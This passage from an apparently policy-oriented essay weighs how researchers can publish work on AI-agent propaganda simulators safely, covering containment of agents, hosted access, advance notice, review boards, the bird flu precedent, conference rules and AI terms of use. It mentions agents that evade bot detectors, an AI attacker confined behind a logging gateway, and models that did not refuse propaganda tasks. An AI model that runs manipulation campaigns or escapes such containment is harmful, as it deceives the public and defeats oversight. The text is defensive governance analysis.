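Logs on fictional topics are safer to publish and may still be useful. A group could run its experiments on both fictional and real topics, check whether detectors perform similarly on the two, and publish only the fictional logs, along with the comparison. Other researchers could train detectors on these logs and use the comparison to judge how far to trust those detectors on real topics. If detectors worked much better on fictional topics, the group would have to explain this and look for another way to share the real-topic logs.

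### Agents that can act only through the simulator

Containment limits what agents can do during an experiment, whereas the controls discussed so far limit what leaves the project afterward. In IO Factory, an agent sees a small part of the simulated platform and proposes one action from a permitted list. A controlling program checks whether this type of agent may take that action in the current phase of the campaign. If so, the simulator carries it out and records it; otherwise, the proposal has no effect.

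This check governs the agent's actions on the simulated platform, but the computers running it need separate protection. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, the AI attacker ran on an internal network and could reach the outside world only through a gateway. The gateway allowed connections to the company running the attacker's language model, and the system blocked and logged all other attempts. A propaganda testbed that relies on a commercial model could use the same design.

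*BotVerse* brings in live posts from Bluesky, so it needs a further precaution: nothing should be sent back. If the program that fetches posts also holds a working Bluesky login, a mistake could let an agent publish there. The safest design gives this program read-only access and keeps account details off the machine.

Containment takes researchers very little effort, and there is no good argument against it. But they can't enforce it after publication, because anyone who has the code can remove the check or connect the agents to something else. In IO Factory, the separation between campaign and platform would probably make it easier to replace the simulated platform with a real one. A project that is safe to run may therefore still need restrictions on who receives a copy.

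### Hosted access for vetted users

*Structured access* lets vetted people use a system under set conditions while its developers keep the code and weights. A university, for example, might run a testbed on its own computers. An outside researcher would apply with a description of the experiment, choose from a menu of campaigns and defences, and receive the results after the university checks them. The university could limit the number of runs, record what each user does and close an account if someone tries to extract finished propaganda.

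Hosting a system avoids the risk that someone given a copy of its code will leak it. Suppose a group gives its code to 200 vetted people, each of whom has a 1% chance of leaking it within a year. If those chances are independent, the probability of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Users of a hosted system never receive a copy, so an attacker would have to break into the host or bribe its staff to get the code.

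A group also can't reliably recall copies it has given out. The attacker in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* was ARTEX, a tool its author withdrew after people abused it. The researchers could still test it because they had a local build. They used it responsibly and didn't pass it on, but others with a copy may be less careful.

Critics of hosted access worry that it favours insiders. A professor at a famous university will get approval more easily than an independent researcher in Nairobi or a journalist investigating the host's partners. The host also learns what its competitors plan to study and could turn down a project that might embarrass it. These problems are serious and need formal safeguards. The host could publish its criteria, give written reasons for refusals and let an outside panel hear appeals. It could also reserve some computing time for applicants without the backing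 of a large institution.

Cost also affects who gets access. Orlando and colleagues report that each round of their small simulation, with 50 agents, took about an hour on a system with two specialised processors, so a run of 50 rounds would take about two days. A host that offered many users repeated runs would need a substantial budget, and if it charged them, access would depend on wealth. But publishing the code doesn't help a researcher who can't afford to run it, so a subsidised host might give that researcher more access than a free download would.

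Vetting can also miss misuse by respectable users. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) points out that a simulated society can help officials test a policy, but also optimise manipulation and social control. A government ministry would pass most identity checks, so the host has to examine what each user wants to run. An experiment to find which warning stops a rumour needs different permissions from one to find which rumour would most weaken the opposition, even if both use the same software.

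### Advance notice and delayed release

A group can warn platforms before it publishes a way around their detectors. IntelEye gave no such notice before it put agents on live platforms. Groups that work only with simulations may also find weaknesses to report. Bu and colleagues' simulated botnet got past many existing detectors because its accounts followed each other in a realistic pattern. Bu and colleagues suggest that such a network may still have few connections to other accounts, and that the number of follows and the way they arise could reveal it. A notice that described both the weakness and this possible remedy would be more useful to a platform than one that described only the weakness.

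The objections are that a large platform might ignore the notice or press the researchers to keep quiet, and that a small one might never hear of it. Security researchers deal with the first problem by setting a deadline, often 90 days, after which they publish whether or not the company has acted. Influence researchers could do the same and send the notice to smaller platforms through an information-sharing centre.

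The group can also delay the release of material it intends to make public. Logs about an election become less useful to propagandists after the vote, and a detector's weakness matters less once the platform has replaced the detector. The delay should therefore end when an event lowers the risk. An arbitrary six-month wait slows other researchers' work and may not help defenders.

A vague promise to release material later is also easy to forget. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* says that a revised version will include the address of its code and data, but gives no date. Nasim and colleagues write that their simulator "will be openly available". There may be good practical reasons for such delays, but readers can't hold anyone to promises this vague. A group could deposit the files with an independent archive on publication and set the release date in advance. Release would then go ahead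 on that date unless the group gave a reason to postpone it.

Competition is the strongest pressure against delaying release. A group that waits may see another publish a similar tool first and receive the credit. Journals could reduce this pressure by recording when a group deposited its work, so that it could release the work later and still get credit for being first.

### Review before publication

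Universities already review many experiments, but mainly to protect participants. Orlando and colleagues note in their ethics statement that their study involved no human subjects or personal data, and *CONSCIENTIA* makes the same point about its simulation. Both are right, and this may be enough for an ordinary ethics board to approve the work. But the people at risk from an operator agent are those who might encounter a copy of it later. Even a board that sees this danger may lack the power to act. In Zurich, the ethics commission considered itself unable to block publication.

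A dedicated review would assess each part of a release separately. The research group would submit the paper, code, prompts and logs, and explain who needs each of them. Reviewers with experience of both influence operations and open science could approve the paper, ask for changes to the logs and send the code to a hosted system. The review would need to happen before the first public version appears, because many AI papers go online months before a conference accepts them.

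Such a panel could become slow, cautious or political. Its members might call a study dangerous because it embarrassed a platform or a government. A short deadline, published reasons and a right of appeal would help. A presumption in favour of publication would also help, by requiring reviewers to identify a specific file and a plausible way to misuse it before they restrict anything.

### How biosecurity reviewers disagreed

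Biologists have tried this kind of review on a more dangerous subject. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States altered bird flu viruses to spread through the air between ferrets. Health authorities wanted to know whether the virus could become a pandemic threat, but the papers included details that might help someone deliberately create such a virus.

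The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity proposed two tiers of access in December 2011. The journals would publish the general findings but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. Scientists and health officials with a legitimate need would get those details through a separate system.

No system existed for sharing the missing parts of the papers with selected laboratories. Somebody would have had to decide which laboratories in which countries qualified, and how to stop hundreds of recipients from passing the details on. Experts convened by the World Health Organization in February 2012 preferred to delay the papers and then publish them in full, partly because they saw no workable way to share the missing parts.

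The advisory board changed its recommendation the following month after reviewing revised versions of both papers. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. All 18 members had read the same Fouchier manuscript and heard the same evidence, but they disagreed about whether its benefits outweighed its risks. Both papers appeared in full later that year.

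Influence researchers could divide their material in much the same way. Everyone might see the finding that operators tend to re-share each other's posts, while only vetted users would see logs about real politicians or a ranking of messages tested on voters. But access to the restricted material would be harder to manage than it was for bird flu. Few laboratories work with dangerous viruses, and they already have safety inspections and licences. The people with a reasonable claim to influence data include platform staff, election officials, academics, journalists and campaigners in every country, and some of them work for political parties.

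Reviewers would also have less evidence than the bird flu experts, who could at least check whether infected ferrets passed the virus to healthy ones. Propaganda reviewers might have only a shift in simulated beliefs, which one could treat as a warning and another as an artefact of the software. They might agree more often about narrower questions, such as whether the logs mention real people, whether anyone has tested the messages on humans, and whether the agents have evaded a detector that is in use. Reviewers should answer these questions separately before they discuss the overall risk, and the published decision should include any split vote.

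The bird flu case also suggests that a group planning to restrict part of its material should set up the access system before it finishes the experiment. Otherwise it may in practice have to choose, as the advisory board did, between publishing everything and giving legitimate users nothing.

### Conference and journal rules

Conferences have some power over release decisions because researchers want their papers accepted. The Association for Computational Linguistics has authors complete a checklist that covers whether they discussed the potential risks of their work. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, also asks in its checklist about safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. Authors can usually answer that a question doesn't apply, or explain why they took no precautions.

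These rules encourage people to write about misuse more than to prevent it. Chen and colleagues discuss the risks specifically and candidly in a section headed "Potential Risks", then publish the extremist prompts a few pages later. They may have had a good scientific reason, since readers need those prompts to judge the experiment. But they wouldn't have to give that reason on a checklist that covers only whether a paper discusses risk. It would be more useful to ask authors to justify releasing each sensitive file.

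Other rules favour openness. NeurIPS asks whether authors provide the code and data needed to reproduce their main results. Since 2025, USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, has expected authors to share their materials unless they explain why they can't. This rule is a good model for influence research because it makes openness the default but allows restrictions. It would also distinguish researchers who withhold code for safety from those who haven't prepared it.

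Conference rules apply only to people who submit papers. Neither a company like IntelEye nor an anonymous developer has to complete a checklist, and a rejected author can post the paper and code online the next day.

### AI companies' terms of use

Researchers who rent a model must also accept its provider's conditions. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibit election interference and political campaigning. Google's December 2024 policy on prohibited uses of generative AI forbids misleading activities, but Google may make exceptions for scientific purposes. Such exceptions are relevant to groups like the Murcia team, which ran its simulated campaigns on Google's Gemini. Because Google doesn't have to grant one, a cautious group would ask for permission in writing.

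Companies that let people download their models can also impose terms. Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 3.3, the model used in the USC experiments, prohibits creating or promoting disinformation and false online engagement. It is unclear whether a rule meant to protect real people covers false engagement between simulated accounts. Meta has no obvious reason to object to such an experiment, but researchers would be safer if the policy explicitly allowed it.

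Terms of use restrain honest researchers more than propagandists. A university that breaks a licence risks its reputation and legal trouble, while someone running a downloaded model in private can ignore the terms. The models in Olejnik's and Chen and colleagues' experiments also did not refuse propaganda work. Olejnik concludes that defenders should put less effort into restricting access to models and more into detecting and disrupting campaigns. He is probably right about models that anyone can already download. Restrictions still make sense for new weights trained to imitate particular people or avoid a particular detector, because attackers don't yet have them.

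### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable general models and requires signatories to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, along with risks from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The Code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting, when it is aimed at large populations or important decision-makers.

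These duties are not aimed at university groups that build a testbed from an existing model. The AI Act also exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Orlando and colleagues, for instance, therefore get no guidance from the Code on whether to publish their prompts.

The Code may nevertheless increase demand for such work, because companies that have to assess manipulation need a way to measure it, and the Code includes simulations among its examples of evaluation methods. A testbed like IO Factory could help a company find out whether a new model coordinates fake accounts more effectively than the last one. But its results would be weak evidence about persuasion until someone compares them with results from human participants. A company that relied on the testbed alone could underestimate or overestimate the risk if the simulated users were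 harder or easier to persuade than real people.

Companies that need these tests every few months will want better operator agents, more realistic audiences and people who know how to build both. Specialist firms may supply all three, and a firm that tests manipulation for an AI company could offer the same software to a political consultant. AI companies could prevent this with contracts that require suppliers to keep their agents contained and disclose their other clients.

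Under the Code, signatories report their assessments to the EU's AI Office and may have to publish summaries, from which they can remove sensitive details. Removing details is reasonable when they describe a working method of manipulation. But if companies pay for the best experiments and publish only summaries, university researchers may have to judge the danger from smaller and older simulations, because only the AI Office and the companies would have the results that could settle the question.
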